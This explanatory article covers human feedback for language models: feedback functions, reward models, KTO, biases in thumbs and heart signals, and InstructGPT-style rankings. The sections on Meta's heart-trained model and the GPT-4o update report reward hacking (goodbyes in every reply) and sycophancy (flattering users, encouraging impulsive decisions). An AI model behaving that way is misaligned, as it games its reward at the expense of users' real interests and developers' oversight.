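# Human feedback as a function of an input and one or more model outputs

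## What it means to treat feedback as a function

In machine learning, human feedback is a person's judgement of something a model has produced. For a language model, which generates text, the judgement may be a click on a thumbs-up button, a mark out of seven, a ranking of several answers by preference or a paragraph of criticism. Developers use these judgements to measure how good a model's texts are and to train the model to write better ones.

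Developers need people's judgements of model outputs because of how language models learn. A developer first trains a model to assign high probability to a very large body of text, most of it from the internet. That text contains errors, insults and prejudice, which a model that imitates it well can reproduce. Automatic measures of quality are a weak check, because the traditional ones count how many words an output shares with a reference text, and a good paraphrase may share few. *Bridging the Gap* (Fernandes, Madaan and colleagues, 2023) surveys research that uses human feedback instead, and defines all forms of that feedback as a family of functions.

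### Inputs, outputs and policies

The definition starts from a model M that takes an input x and produces an output y. X is the set of all possible inputs and Y is the set of all possible outputs, and their contents depend on the task. In summarisation, X contains documents and Y contains summaries. For a chat assistant, X contains conversation histories and Y contains replies. An input can also be an image, as in captioning, but the preprint of *Bridging the Gap* (2023) restricts outputs to natural language.

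A language model is a probability distribution, P(y | x), the probability of output y given input x, rather than a store of one fixed output for each input. The model computes the probability of a sentence by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens (words or parts of words), each conditional on the tokens before it. If a three-token answer has token probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the whole answer has probability 0.36. To obtain a text, a developer can search for the most probable output or draw one at random. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trying to earn a numerical reward, researchers usually call such a distribution a policy, and they use the same term for a language model in training. Two random draws from a policy for the same input will often be different texts, so a developer can ask an annotator (any person whose judgement is recorded, whether a hired worker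 or an ordinary user) which is better.

### The definition, symbol by symbol

Fernandes and colleagues write a feedback function as

h : X × Y₁ × … × Yₙ → F

The letter h names one particular rule for giving feedback. The left side of the arrow shows what the rule takes, which is one input from X and n outputs, one for each numbered place. The crosses mean "together with". When n is 1, the annotator judges a single text. The input can be empty, since an annotator can judge whether a sentence is fluent without seeing the prompt behind it. F, on the right side of the arrow, is the feedback space, the set of all values the rule can return, and f is a single value from it. The word "family" in the definition means that there are many such rules, with different values of n and different feedback spaces.

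In the survey's simplest case, an annotator labels one output good or bad, so the number of outputs, n, is 1 and the set of possible feedback values, F, is {0, 1}. Changing n or F gives the other kinds of feedback.

| Kind of feedback | Outputs judged together | Feedback space F | Example of a value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 1 | {0, 1} | 1 |
| Numerical score | 1 | a set of numbers, such as 1 to 7 | 5 |
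| Ranking | n, at least 2 | the orders of n items, with or without ties | A > C > B |
| Text | usually 1 | all written comments | "Leaves out the main objection." |
| Vector of scores | usually 1 | lists of d numbers, one per aspect | fluency 1, relevance 0.7 |
| Corrected output | 1 | Y itself, or lists of edits | "are" → "is" |
| Marked error spans | 1 | sets of passages, each with an error type and a severity | "are": fluency, minor |

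One example in the survey applies several feedback functions to the same input and output. The input is a Portuguese sentence meaning that the best food in the world is Portuguese, and the model's translation is "The worst food in the world are Portuguese." A scoring function might return 0.7. A function that returns error spans, in the style professional translators use for evaluation, marks "worst" as a major accuracy error and "are" as a minor fluency error. A correcting function replaces "worst" with "best" and "are" with "is". The score alone does not show that the translation reverses the meaning.

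The number of outputs matters as much as the feedback space. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, call this number the arity of the feedback. An annotator who sees one output at a time has nothing to compare it with, and so must apply their own standard consistently from one text to the next. An annotator who sees two or more comparable outputs can judge them against each other, though a long ranking takes more mental effort than a single comparison. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, similarly distinguish "absolute" from "relative" feedback. They count feedback as relative only when the annotator sees the alternatives together. They acknowledge that this boundary is partly a convention, because a person who rates texts one after another may well compare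 each with the last.

### One prompt, four outputs

Suppose a prompt asks how long to boil an egg so that the yolk stays soft, and a policy produces four outputs. One annotator might judge them as follows.

| Output | Good answer? | Score, 1 to 7 | Place in ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: "Six to seven minutes in boiling water, then cool it under the tap." | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| B: "About six minutes." | 1 | 6 | 2 |
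| C: "Twelve minutes." | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| D: "Soft-boiled eggs are a popular breakfast." | 0 | 2 | 3 |

The yes-or-no column comes from applying a function with n = 1 four times, while the ranking A > B > D > C comes from applying a function with n = 4 once. Other functions return values that do not fit in a column. The annotator's comment on C is that twelve minutes makes the yolk hard, and their correction is "About six minutes." Their separate scores for B's accuracy and completeness form the vector (7, 4).

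The yes-or-no labels do not show which of A and B is better. The ranking does, but it does not show that C and D are useless, since four excellent answers could also be ranked from best to worst.

The number of possible results limits how much information each format can convey. Four yes-or-no labels allow 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 results. A strict ranking of four items allows 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24, or 75 if the annotator may declare ties. Four scores from 1 to 7 allow 7⁴ = 2,401. Information is usually measured in bits, where one bit settles a choice between two possibilities. The number of bits is the base-2 logarithm of the number of results, which gives 4 bits for the labels, about 4.6 for the strict ranking and about 11.2 for the scores. A written comment is limited only by its length. The preprint of *Bridging the Gap* describes a similar trade-off, in which simpler formats are easier to collect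 and use but convey less information.

### Why capacity is not information about quality

These figures are upper limits. They measure how many results a format permits, but a developer wants to know how much the results show about which outputs are good.

One reason for the gap is that annotators may rarely use some of the values. *The Information in Emotion Communication* (2020) gives the example of a feeling that is either present or absent. Knowing its state provides about 0.99 bits if the feeling is present 45% of the time, but about 0.29 bits if it is present 5% of the time. By the same calculation, an annotator who approves 95% of outputs supplies roughly 0.29 bits per label, although the format can carry up to 1 bit.

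Varied answers may have little to do with quality. The relevant measure is mutual information, which is how much we learn about one variable by knowing another. An annotator who scores every text by its length may use the whole scale from 1 to 7 and still reveal nothing about accuracy. Random slips also reduce mutual information, so a format that could carry a lot of information per answer can carry less than expected.

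One objection to that last point is that scores can be sorted into an order, so they seem to contain everything a ranking contains and more. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) tested this argument in seven experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The researchers gave each task to 100 people, randomly assigning each person to either enter numbers or pick the larger of two items. They then converted the numbers into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive answers was larger, and counted the errors in both the converted and the direct comparisons.

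Direct comparisons had fewer errors than converted ones in all seven tasks, and were faster to make. For distances between cities, 17% of the direct comparisons were wrong, against 46% of the converted ones. For the areas of circles, the figures were 6% and 18%. Shah and colleagues suggest that people do not compare two things by mentally scoring each and subtracting. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) says the tempting argument is flawed because it assumes that scores and comparisons have the same kind of statistical fluctuation.

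It is less clear how far this carries over to judging a language model's text. Five of the seven tasks had a correct numerical answer, and a reply to a prompt seldom has one. The task closest to judging text, rating advertising taglines, had no correct answer, so the researchers counted disagreement between subjects as error. The gap between the two formats was smallest on that task (29% against 31%). Shah and colleagues also find, in their mathematical analysis, that the error of the final estimates shrinks with the number of judgements at the same rate in both formats. Comparisons are more accurate only when their noise is low enough to make up for the fact that each one carries at most one bit.

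### The human function and the reward model

Suppose the feedback is a score and a developer wants a policy that earns high scores. The goal is to adjust the model's parameters so that h(x, M(x)), averaged over the inputs, is as large as possible. But h is a person's judgment, so there is no formula for it, and the developer can learn its value for a given input and output only by having someone read the text and score it.

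Reinforcement learning needs many such values, including values for new texts, because the policy changes during training and keeps producing outputs that nobody has judged. REINFORCE, a standard algorithm, draws an output y, obtains h(x, y) and shifts the policy's parameters in the direction that makes y more probable, by an amount proportional to that value. A hypothetical training run of 10,000 updates with 500 outputs each would require five million judgements. At a minute each, that is about 83,000 hours, or some forty years of full-time work for one annotator. Kaufmann and colleagues add that training would stall while waiting for each judgement, and that people find it hard to give numerical rewards consistently.

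Developers therefore collect a limited number of judgements and train a second model to imitate them. Fernandes and colleagues call it a feedback model; the more common name is reward model. They write it as

ĥ : X × Y → ℝ

where ℝ is the set of real numbers and the hat over the h marks an approximation. For scores, training the reward model is ordinary curve fitting. If the annotator gave an output 5 and the reward model computes 4.2, the squared difference is 0.64, and the training procedure adjusts the reward model to make such differences small on average.

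For rankings, the human function takes several outputs and returns an order, whereas the reward model takes one output and returns a number. To connect them, developers must assume how scores lead to preferences. They most often use the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance of preferring one output to another depends only on the difference between their scores. Once the reward model has learned from enough judgements, it can score millions of outputs without a person present. The number of judgements needed varies, but Fernandes and colleagues cite a finding that reward models of various sizes did little better than chance with fewer than 1,000 comparisons.

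Some training methods don't need a reward model. A developer can train the policy only on outputs that annotators approved, but then the policy learns nothing from the rejected ones. A developer can also train the policy directly on a fixed set of rankings, and the survey cites work that claims this matches or outperforms reinforcement learning with a reward model. Developers need ĥ when the policy must get feedback on texts it produces during training.

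Substituting ĥ for h introduces error, because the reward model matches people's judgments only approximately, and mostly on texts like those they judged. Training will push a policy towards any outputs that ĥ scores highly, including those that people would dislike. Researchers call this overoptimisation, and a common precaution is to subtract a penalty from the reward when the policy moves far from the model it started as.

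### The limits that the survey states

Fernandes and colleagues call their definition a simplification. People may give different, even contradictory, feedback on the same outputs, and a single function may be unable to capture that variety. If one annotator returns A > B and another returns B > A for the same prompt, no function h can return both. When they discuss disagreement, they give each of K annotators a separate function, h₁ to h_K.

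They also exclude methods in which models interact with people to improve learning, such as active learning. In active learning, as Kaufmann and colleagues describe it, the learning system selects which items to have labeled, usually those where its predictions are most uncertain, to learn more from fewer answers. With the egg prompt, such a system might skip the pair A and C, where it already predicts the answer confidently, and request feedback on A and B. A feedback function gives the value for whatever input and outputs the annotator sees. It doesn't cover how they were chosen, although that choice determines which parts of h a developer observes.

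Metz and colleagues consider the survey's treatment of formats a minor part of it that lacks a common framework, and their own formalisation covers more of the circumstances in which people give feedback. They condition feedback on a "feedback state", which consists of the state of the person (such as knowledge or exhaustion), the state of the interface (including what information the person can see) and the state of the model. They also include a probability distribution that governs which behaviour people see, so the formalisation can describe a strategy for choosing questions. A developer who wants to use these extra arguments has to measure them, and a database of prompts, outputs and labels does not normally record how tired the person was.

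### A function or a probability distribution

A mathematical function always returns the same value for the same arguments, so if h(x, A, B) is "A is better" once, it is "A is better" every time. Modeling feedback as a probability distribution is a weaker assumption, because the same arguments can produce different answers. The distribution might assign 0.7 to "A is better" and 0.3 to "B is better", and each answer is one draw from it.

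To test whether people behave like functions, researchers can ask the same person the same question twice. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes such a test, from a study in which participants chose between two answers to questions they had earlier put to ChatGPT. Ten participants returned after three days and repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their previous choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 cases, or 68.0%. They did so in 73.9% of the comparisons where they had first rated that answer "much better" and 58.6% of those where they had rated it "slightly better". The sample is small, and some of the changes may be weak preferences that became ties, since participants could also choose "about the same". Because of this result, the researchers used only the strong preferences to train and test their reward model.

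Annotators are more consistent on other tasks. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale and later saw some of the pairs again in reversed order. No repeated rating differed from the original by more than one point. People probably judge the similarity of two texts more consistently than their own preferences, but the criterion is also more lenient because it counts a change from 3 to 4 as stable, while a function would have to return 3 both times. For most collections of judgements, nobody knows how consistent the annotators were. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) cites a count in which 56 of more than 80,000 papers in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of computational linguistics, report a repeat test of this kind.

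The definition can accommodate unsteady answers if the function returns a probability distribution over the feedback space F instead of a value from F. For yes-or-no feedback, this is a single number between 0 and 1, the probability of a yes, which can be stable even when individual answers are not. *Quality Estimation for Image Captions Based on Large-scale Human Evaluations* (2019) estimates this probability by asking about ten people whether a caption is good and averaging their answers. The study repeated the procedure for 509 captions four weeks later, with different raters. The average difference between the two estimates was 0.015, so the ratings had not drifted as a whole, and the estimates for 85% of the captions changed by no more than 0.25.

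The differences had a standard deviation of 0.212. If each caption had a fixed probability of approval of one half, and every rating were an independent draw, chance alone would produce about 0.22. The shifts between the two rounds are therefore roughly what ten draws from an unchanging distribution would give. A single rating is much less informative, because a caption that 95% of raters approve and one that only 55% approve are both more likely than not to get a "good" from one rater.

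## Thumbs up and thumbs down in deployed chat assistants

When a user presses the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button beneath a chat assistant's reply, the developer obtains one value of a function h : X × Y → {0, 1}, where 1 means thumbs up and 0 means thumbs down. The annotator is an ordinary user with no instructions to follow. A single value carries little information, but the developer of an assistant with millions of users can collect very many of them at almost no cost.

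The training methods with the best results in 2023 could not use such clicks directly, because they needed an annotator's choice between two outputs for the same input. In *KTO*, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) derived a training objective that needs only an input, an output and a label of good or bad. KTO stands for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, after the two psychologists whose prospect theory describes how people value uncertain gains and losses.

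### The KTO objective step by step

The derivation first defines a reward in terms of the policy itself, so the developer does not have to train a reward model. Let π(y | x) be the probability that the policy assigns to an output, and let π_ref(y | x) be the probability under a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage of training. The reward is the logarithm of their ratio:

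r(x, y) = log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

At the start of training, the two models assign the same probabilities, so every reward is 0. An output's reward rises to about 0.69 if its probability doubles and falls to about −0.69 if it halves. Small changes add up over a long text, so a 200-token reply has a reward of about 12 if each token has become 6% more probable.

This log-ratio deserves the name of reward because of a known result about reinforcement learning. Developers usually maximise the average of some reward r* minus c times the penalty for moving away from the reference model. The best policy for that goal is

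π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r*(x, y) / c) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r*(x, y) = c · log [π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + c · log Z(x)

The last term is the same for every output to a given input, so it doesn't affect how those outputs rank. The best policy's log-ratio therefore ranks them exactly as r* does. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on pairs of outputs without a reward model, relies on the same identity.

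In prospect theory, people judge an outcome z as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point z₀. Tversky and Kahneman proposed, based on experiments with monetary gambles, that a gain has the value (z − z₀)^α and a loss has the value −λ(z₀ − z)^α. The median person had an α of 0.88 and a λ of 2.25, so a loss weighed 2.25 times as much as a gain of the same size.

Ethayarajh and colleagues assume that people judge a reply against everything the model might have written, so they set z₀ to the average reward of the policy's current outputs for the input. This average is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of the policy from the reference model, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If training makes a good output more likely only through a crude change that moves the whole policy away from the reference model, z₀ rises too, and the output's reward gains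 nothing relative to z₀. The policy makes progress by learning what distinguishes the good output from the others.

Computing z₀ exactly would require fresh samples from the policy at every step, which is slow. The researchers instead pair each input in the current batch with the next input's output and average the log-ratios of these mismatched pairs. If the average is negative, they use 0. They avoid the matching outputs because people have often chosen those as especially good or bad, which makes their rewards unusually large. They acknowledge that this estimate is biased.

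The value of an example then depends on its label:

- thumbs up: v(x, y) = λ_D · σ(s · (r(x, y) − z₀))
- thumbs down: v(x, y) = λ_U · σ(s · (z₀ − r(x, y)))

The logistic function σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−t) rises in an S-shape from 0 to 1. It replaces the power function of prospect theory, whose exponent made training numerically unstable. The setting s (β in the paper, 0.1 by default) controls how quickly the value levels off. The weights λ_D and λ_U, for desirable and undesirable outputs, replace the single λ. The loss for an example is its weight minus v, and training minimizes the average loss.

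Suppose both weights are 1, s is 0.1, z₀ is 2 and a reply has a reward of 12. A thumbs up gives the reply a value of σ(1), or 0.73, and a loss of 0.27. A thumbs down gives it a value of σ(−1), or 0.27, and a loss of 0.73. Training reduces the loss, so it pushes the rewards of approved replies above the reference point and those of rejected replies below it.

The S-shape also determines which examples matter most. The curve's slope peaks at 0.25 in the middle and is below 0.01 at t = 5. An approved reply whose reward is far below z₀ therefore hardly changes the policy. This helps if the user pressed the wrong button, but hurts if the label is right and the policy has yet to learn from it. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) applies the objective to a small classifier and describes it as a variant of logistic regression that adds this damping and the two separate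 weights.

Separate weights are useful because thumbs up and thumbs down seldom arrive in equal numbers. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing them so that the good examples' total weight is 1 to 1.5 times that of the bad ones. With 9,000 thumbs up and 1,000 thumbs down, a developer could set λ_D to 1 and λ_U to anything from 6 to 9. They suggest giving the bad examples more total weight in tasks where avoiding failures matters most, such as preventing toxic text.

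Ethayarajh and colleagues concede that people almost certainly do not perceive the quality of text as they perceive monetary gambles. The case for the objective rests instead on how well it trains models. Removing the reference point lowered accuracy by 4.0 percentage points on a set of mathematics problems and by 3.6 points on a set of hard reasoning tasks. Replacing the S-curve with a straight line lowered accuracy on the reasoning tasks from 52.6% to 6.1%.

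### Single labels compared with pairs

To compare KTO with DPO, Ethayarajh and colleagues split the pairs in existing datasets, labelling the preferred output in each pair good and the other bad. They call this a naive assumption, since the worse of two excellent answers is not a bad answer. They trained Pythia and Llama models of 1 to 30 billion parameters and had GPT-4 judge the results. When both methods followed ordinary fine-tuning on good examples, KTO performed about as well as DPO at every size. Without that fine-tuning, KTO was better on the three Llama models, significantly so on two, and there was no significant difference on the Pythia models.

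Splitting pairs might have given KTO an advantage, because the data still contained a bad output to match every good one. To test this, the researchers discarded 90% of the good outputs when training one Llama model, and KTO still outperformed DPO. In another test, they kept only one output per input, which cut the training data by 72%, and KTO again outperformed DPO.

These comparisons from 2024 now belong to the history of the subject, and later work has been less favourable. Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, found that KTO gained only about half as much as DPO over ordinary fine-tuning on Anthropic-HH, a well-known collection of pairs. They also explained why single labels can do the work of pairs at all. Let r₁ be the reward of a good output and r₀ that of a bad one. The loss that DPO minimises for the pair is −log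 σ(r₁ − r₀), and for any two rewards

−log σ(r₁ − r₀) < −log σ(r₁) − log σ(−r₀)

The right-hand side is the loss of an ordinary classifier that separates good outputs from bad ones. Each of its terms involves only one output, so a developer can lower an upper bound on the DPO loss without pairing outputs. With rewards of 1 for the good output and −1 for the bad one, the left side is 0.13 and the right side is 0.63, so the bound can be well above the loss. Subtracting a suitable constant from all rewards brings the two sides closer, and in the experiments this improved the trained models.

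The argument assumes that good and bad labels come from the same mix of prompts, which is unlikely with clicks from real users. If an assistant writes well and programs badly, most of its thumbs up will come from writing prompts and most of its thumbs down from programming prompts. To correct for this, Jung and colleagues estimate the chance that each prompt came with a thumbs up rather than a thumbs down. They then weight each rejected output by the chance of a thumbs up divided by the chance of a thumbs down. A thumbs down on a programming prompt with a 20% chance of a thumbs up gets a weight of 0.25, and one on a writing prompt with an 80% chance gets a weight of 4. They report that their method did better than the alternatives when the prompts differed in this way, though they created the labels from helpfulness scores, counting 5 as a thumbs up and anything lower as a thumbs down.

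Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback*, show how these methods can fail when a thumbs down does not mean "bad". To adapt a model to one person, they treated that person's past writing as thumbs up and other people's writing as thumbs down. On several tasks, both KTO and Jung and colleagues' method did worse than fine-tuning on the person's texts alone. For news headlines, KTO scored 0.191 and fine-tuning scored 0.203 on a measure of word overlap with what the person actually wrote. Other people's headlines are mostly good, so training against them also penalised the general skill of writing headlines. Ma and colleagues reached 0.215 by subtracting an estimate of what the two groups of texts have in common.

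### Hearts and thumbs at Meta

Deployed assistants commonly receive labels that do not quite mean "bad". In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model on reactions from users of Meta AI, Meta's chatbot. They first compared three reactions to see which best predicted retention, which they defined as whether a user was active between 8 and 14 days after their first day.

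| Reaction on the user's first day | Change in the odds of retention when the reaction's rate is 10 percentage points higher |
|---|---|
| Love (a heart) | +8% |
| Thumbs up | +5% |
| Thumbs down | −7% |

These associations are modest. For a user with a 50% chance of staying, 8% higher odds mean a chance of about 52%. The analysis controls for how many prompts users sent and how many images they requested on the first day, but people who enjoy chatbots may both leave more hearts and return more often, whatever the replies are like. Han and colleagues chose the heart because it had the strongest positive association, was common enough and was easy to interpret.

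About 0.1% of the assistant's messages receive a heart. The researchers assembled a million examples, increased the share with hearts to 10%, and trained a reward model to predict whether a reply would receive one. They labeled every reply without a heart 0, whether the user disliked it, felt indifferent, or didn't know about the feature.

They then trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with three reward models, for helpfulness, safety and hearts. The first two had fixed weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and the weight on hearts was 0 for a baseline version, 0.1 for a moderate version and 0.3 for an aggressive one. In a live test, randomly assigned users sent each version at least a million prompts. The moderate version received 9.7% more hearts than the baseline, an increase that only just reached statistical significance, and the aggressive version received 28% more. With hearts on 0.1% of baseline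 replies, a 28% increase means about 280 extra hearts per million replies.

Some of the increase came from reward hacking, where a policy earns a high reward in a way the developers did not intend. Users often leave a heart as they end a conversation, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to receive one. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% in the baseline to 2.0% in the moderate version and 2.8% in the aggressive one. In some conversations the aggressive version included a goodbye in every reply, even when the user typed only gibberish. Both trained versions also produced about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The average score from the helpfulness reward model fell by 4% for the moderate version and 16% for the aggressive one.

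The reward model for hearts also penalised justified refusals, since users rarely leave a heart on a reply that refuses their request. Filtering the training data barely reduced this penalty, so Han and colleagues relied on the separate safety reward to counteract it.

### Values that nobody records

The function h assigns a value to every input and output. In a deployed assistant, the developer sees that value only when someone clicks, and at Meta users gave a heart to only 1 in 1,000 replies. The recorded feedback therefore depends on both whether the user liked the reply and whether they clicked.

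Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, write this as a product. Taking the copying of a reply as the signal, they set

observed feedback = preference × action

where each quantity is 0 or 1. The record shows a 1 only if the user liked the reply and was also inclined to act. A 0 can come from a user who disliked the reply or from one who was satisfied just to read it. Users often copy a good answer to a factual question, whereas in open-ended conversation they seldom copy anything, however much they enjoy it.

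How much a developer can learn from a missing click therefore depends on how often people click. Suppose 60% of users like a reply and, independently of that, 10% of users copy the replies they like. The chance that a user who did not copy the reply still liked it is (0.6 × 0.9) / (1 − 0.6 × 0.1), or about 57%, so the developer has learned almost nothing. If 90% of users copied the replies they liked, the same calculation would give 13%, and not copying would be good evidence of dislike.

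Wang and colleagues train one estimator for preference and another for the tendency to act, and use both to divide the silent cases into likely approvals and likely rejections. They prove that the method is unbiased if the estimated probabilities for this division are correct. This is hard to achieve because the record directly shows only how often users both like a reply and act on it. For example, a reply that 60% like and 10% would copy produces the same 6% rate as one that 30% like and 20% would copy. The researchers tested the method on datasets with known labels, hiding some to imitate silent users, so its accuracy for users who are actually silent is still unknown.

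With thumbs, unlike with copying, displeased users can click too. This does not solve the problem, because pleased and displeased users may click at different rates. Suppose 1,000 users see each of two replies, and 60% like each one. For reply A, 10% of pleased users and 2% of displeased users click. For reply B, 4% of both groups click.

| | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|
| Users who like it | 600 | 600 |
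| Users who dislike it | 400 | 400 |
| Thumbs up | 60 | 24 |
| Thumbs down | 8 | 16 |
| No click | 932 | 960 |
| Thumbs up as a share of clicks | 88% | 60% |
| Thumbs up as a share of all users | 6.0% | 2.4% |

The replies are equally popular, but A looks much better by either measure. More than 88% of B's users would have to approve of it for B to overtake A's share of clicks. More data would not help, since a million users would produce the same percentages with greater precision.

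In general, if a proportion p of users like a reply, and pleased and displeased users click at rates a and b, then

thumbs up / thumbs down = p / (1 − p) × a / b

For reply A, this is 1.5 × 5 = 7.5 thumbs up for every thumbs down. When a is larger than b, positive opinions are overrepresented in the feedback, so the assistant looks more popular than it is. If the ratio a / b were the same for every reply, the developer would overestimate them all but still rank them correctly. The ranking can be wrong when the ratio varies between replies.

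### Four biases in user signals

A later project at Meta provides evidence that it varies. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe fifteen successive versions of a model that plays characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They trained models to predict several kinds of user behaviour, including thumbs up, thumbs down, hearts and whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes. They concluded that these predictions were unsuitable as a direct target for reinforcement learning, and gave four reasons.

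The first problem is that approval can come late. Users often leave no reaction when the assistant asks a clarifying question, then give a thumbs up to the concrete answer that follows. The question may have made that answer possible, but the thumbs up is recorded only for the answer. A model trained to predict thumbs up therefore scores long answers higher than clarifying questions. The user may be judging the whole exchange, but the feedback function assigns the value to a single output.

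Users also tend to click at the end of a conversation, where thanks and good wishes are common. Training on these clicks rewards flattery and goodbyes, much as Han and colleagues found with heart reactions.

The third problem is that the ratio of positive to negative labels differs greatly between uses, such as romantic role-play and image generation. A reward model can then predict labels fairly well from the type of conversation alone, without assessing the reply. Jung and colleagues' weighting by prompt addresses a version of this problem, but it cannot distinguish between tasks the assistant does worse and tasks whose users are quicker to complain.

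Finally, the predictions depended too heavily on the mood of earlier turns. If a user had already expressed delight, the next reply got a high score even when it was mediocre. A feedback function may legitimately depend on earlier turns, since they are part of the input x. But the policy can change only its reply, so a score that mostly reflects earlier turns provides little training signal.

Nie and colleagues present these as observations from their own product and do not give the size of each effect. Their account is still useful because they had both users' clicks and live tests of the resulting models, which few outside researchers have.

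### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

All four biases concern clicks that misrepresent what users think of a reply. Clicks can also mislead a developer when users sincerely like behaviour that the developer does not want. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update that made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

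The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, including ones involving user feedback, memory and fresher data, had each looked beneficial alone but may together have made the model more sycophantic. It believed that the changes had combined to weaken the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also said that user feedback, such as the thumbs data, can sometimes favour more agreeable replies and had likely amplified the shift. OpenAI gave no figures for how much each change contributed.

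OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. Its automated evaluations looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model. OpenAI says it looks at thumbs, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use in such trials. The trial was therefore likely to share a weakness of the signal used to train the model. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' response and later called that the wrong decision.

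In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A user who enjoys a flattering reply and clicks thumbs up has reported their reaction accurately. But the labels would not have shown whether the advice served users well a month later, even if every user had rated every reply.

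### Ranking candidates and combining signals

None of these developers concluded that thumbs ratings are useless. In the same account of the failed update, OpenAI says that the ratings are often useful and that a thumbs down usually means something went wrong.

One use of the reward model is to compare candidate models before release. Han and colleagues gave the same 10,000 prompts to ten earlier versions of their assistant, none of them trained to earn hearts, and scored the replies with the reward model. The average scores correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts that each version received in live tests. Using the same prompts for every version removes differences in topic. If users also click in much the same way for every version, the remaining biases affect all the candidates about equally, as when a / b is constant in the formula above.

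The correlation shows only that the reward model can predict hearts, not that hearts measure satisfaction. The version that kept saying goodbye did receive more hearts. Han and colleagues recommend using the score in release decisions only alongside separate checks of helpfulness, factuality, instruction following and safety, because on its own it would mainly reward a positive tone.

Nie and colleagues use clicks in a more limited way during training. They generate several replies to a prompt, rank them mainly by a reward model trained on the choices of hired annotators, and fine-tune the policy on the best. The ranking also includes scores that predict whether the user will give a thumbs up and whether they will continue the conversation. The policy can still pick up a bias from the chosen replies, but it has less opportunity to exploit it than in reinforcement learning, where training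 repeatedly adjusts the policy's outputs to raise the score.

They also treat an unusually high score as a warning. In their twelfth version, the reward model trained on user traffic preferred the new replies to the previous version's 70.7% of the time, well above the usual 50% to 65%, but engagement per active user fell by 2.9% in the live test. They now aim to keep that preference rate below 65%.

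## Pairwise comparisons and rankings in summarisation and instruction following

Hiring annotators to compare outputs side by side avoids two problems with clicks. Annotators answer every question, so the developer does not have to interpret missing responses. They also compare outputs for the same input, so an easy topic cannot make one output look better. In the simplest case, the feedback function takes two outputs and returns the better one, h : X × Y × Y → {first, second}. Two OpenAI projects from 2020 and 2022 established the usual way to collect such judgements and train a reward model on them. Their models are long out of date, but newer methods still start from their loss function.

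### Two summaries of a Reddit post

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarise posts from Reddit, a discussion site whose users often add a short summary to a long post. About two thirds of the posts were about relationships. For each post, the researchers took summaries from several sources, including the current policy, earlier models and the post's author, and sent them to annotators in pairs.

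The annotators first read the summaries without the post and wrote down what they took each one to mean. This exposed ambiguities that someone who had already read the post might have missed. They then compared the two summaries and marked on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one was better. The researchers asked them to consider six qualities, roughly in order of importance: essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style. There was no fixed rule for weighing these qualities against each other, so annotators had to learn how from practice and feedback.

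The published dataset contains 64,832 comparisons. Annotators agreed with one another 72% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. On a subset that researchers also judged, annotators agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Agreement ranged from about 65% for the least proficient annotators on the hardest pairs to about 85% for the most proficient annotators on the easiest pairs. It reached about 95% between researchers who had discussed the comparisons. Much of the disagreement therefore probably did not come from settled differences in taste.

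Taking the majority view of three annotators raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. The researchers still collected only one judgement for most pairs so they could cover more pairs with the same effort.

Annotators preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter policy trained this way to those written by the posts' authors 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times larger that had learned only by imitating human summaries. Some of the gain came from length. Adjusting for length lowered the largest policy's preference rate by about five points, to roughly 65%.

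### Four to nine replies to a prompt

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, which extended the method from summaries to many kinds of instructions. Most of the prompts came from customers trying out OpenAI's models on its website. About 40 contractors judged the outputs.

Each annotator saw one prompt with four to nine outputs. They first scored every output from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it failed to follow the instruction or gave harmful advice. They then ranked all the outputs from best to worst, and the interface encouraged ties between outputs of similar quality. The annotators applied three kinds of feedback function to the same outputs, but the reward model learned only from the rankings.

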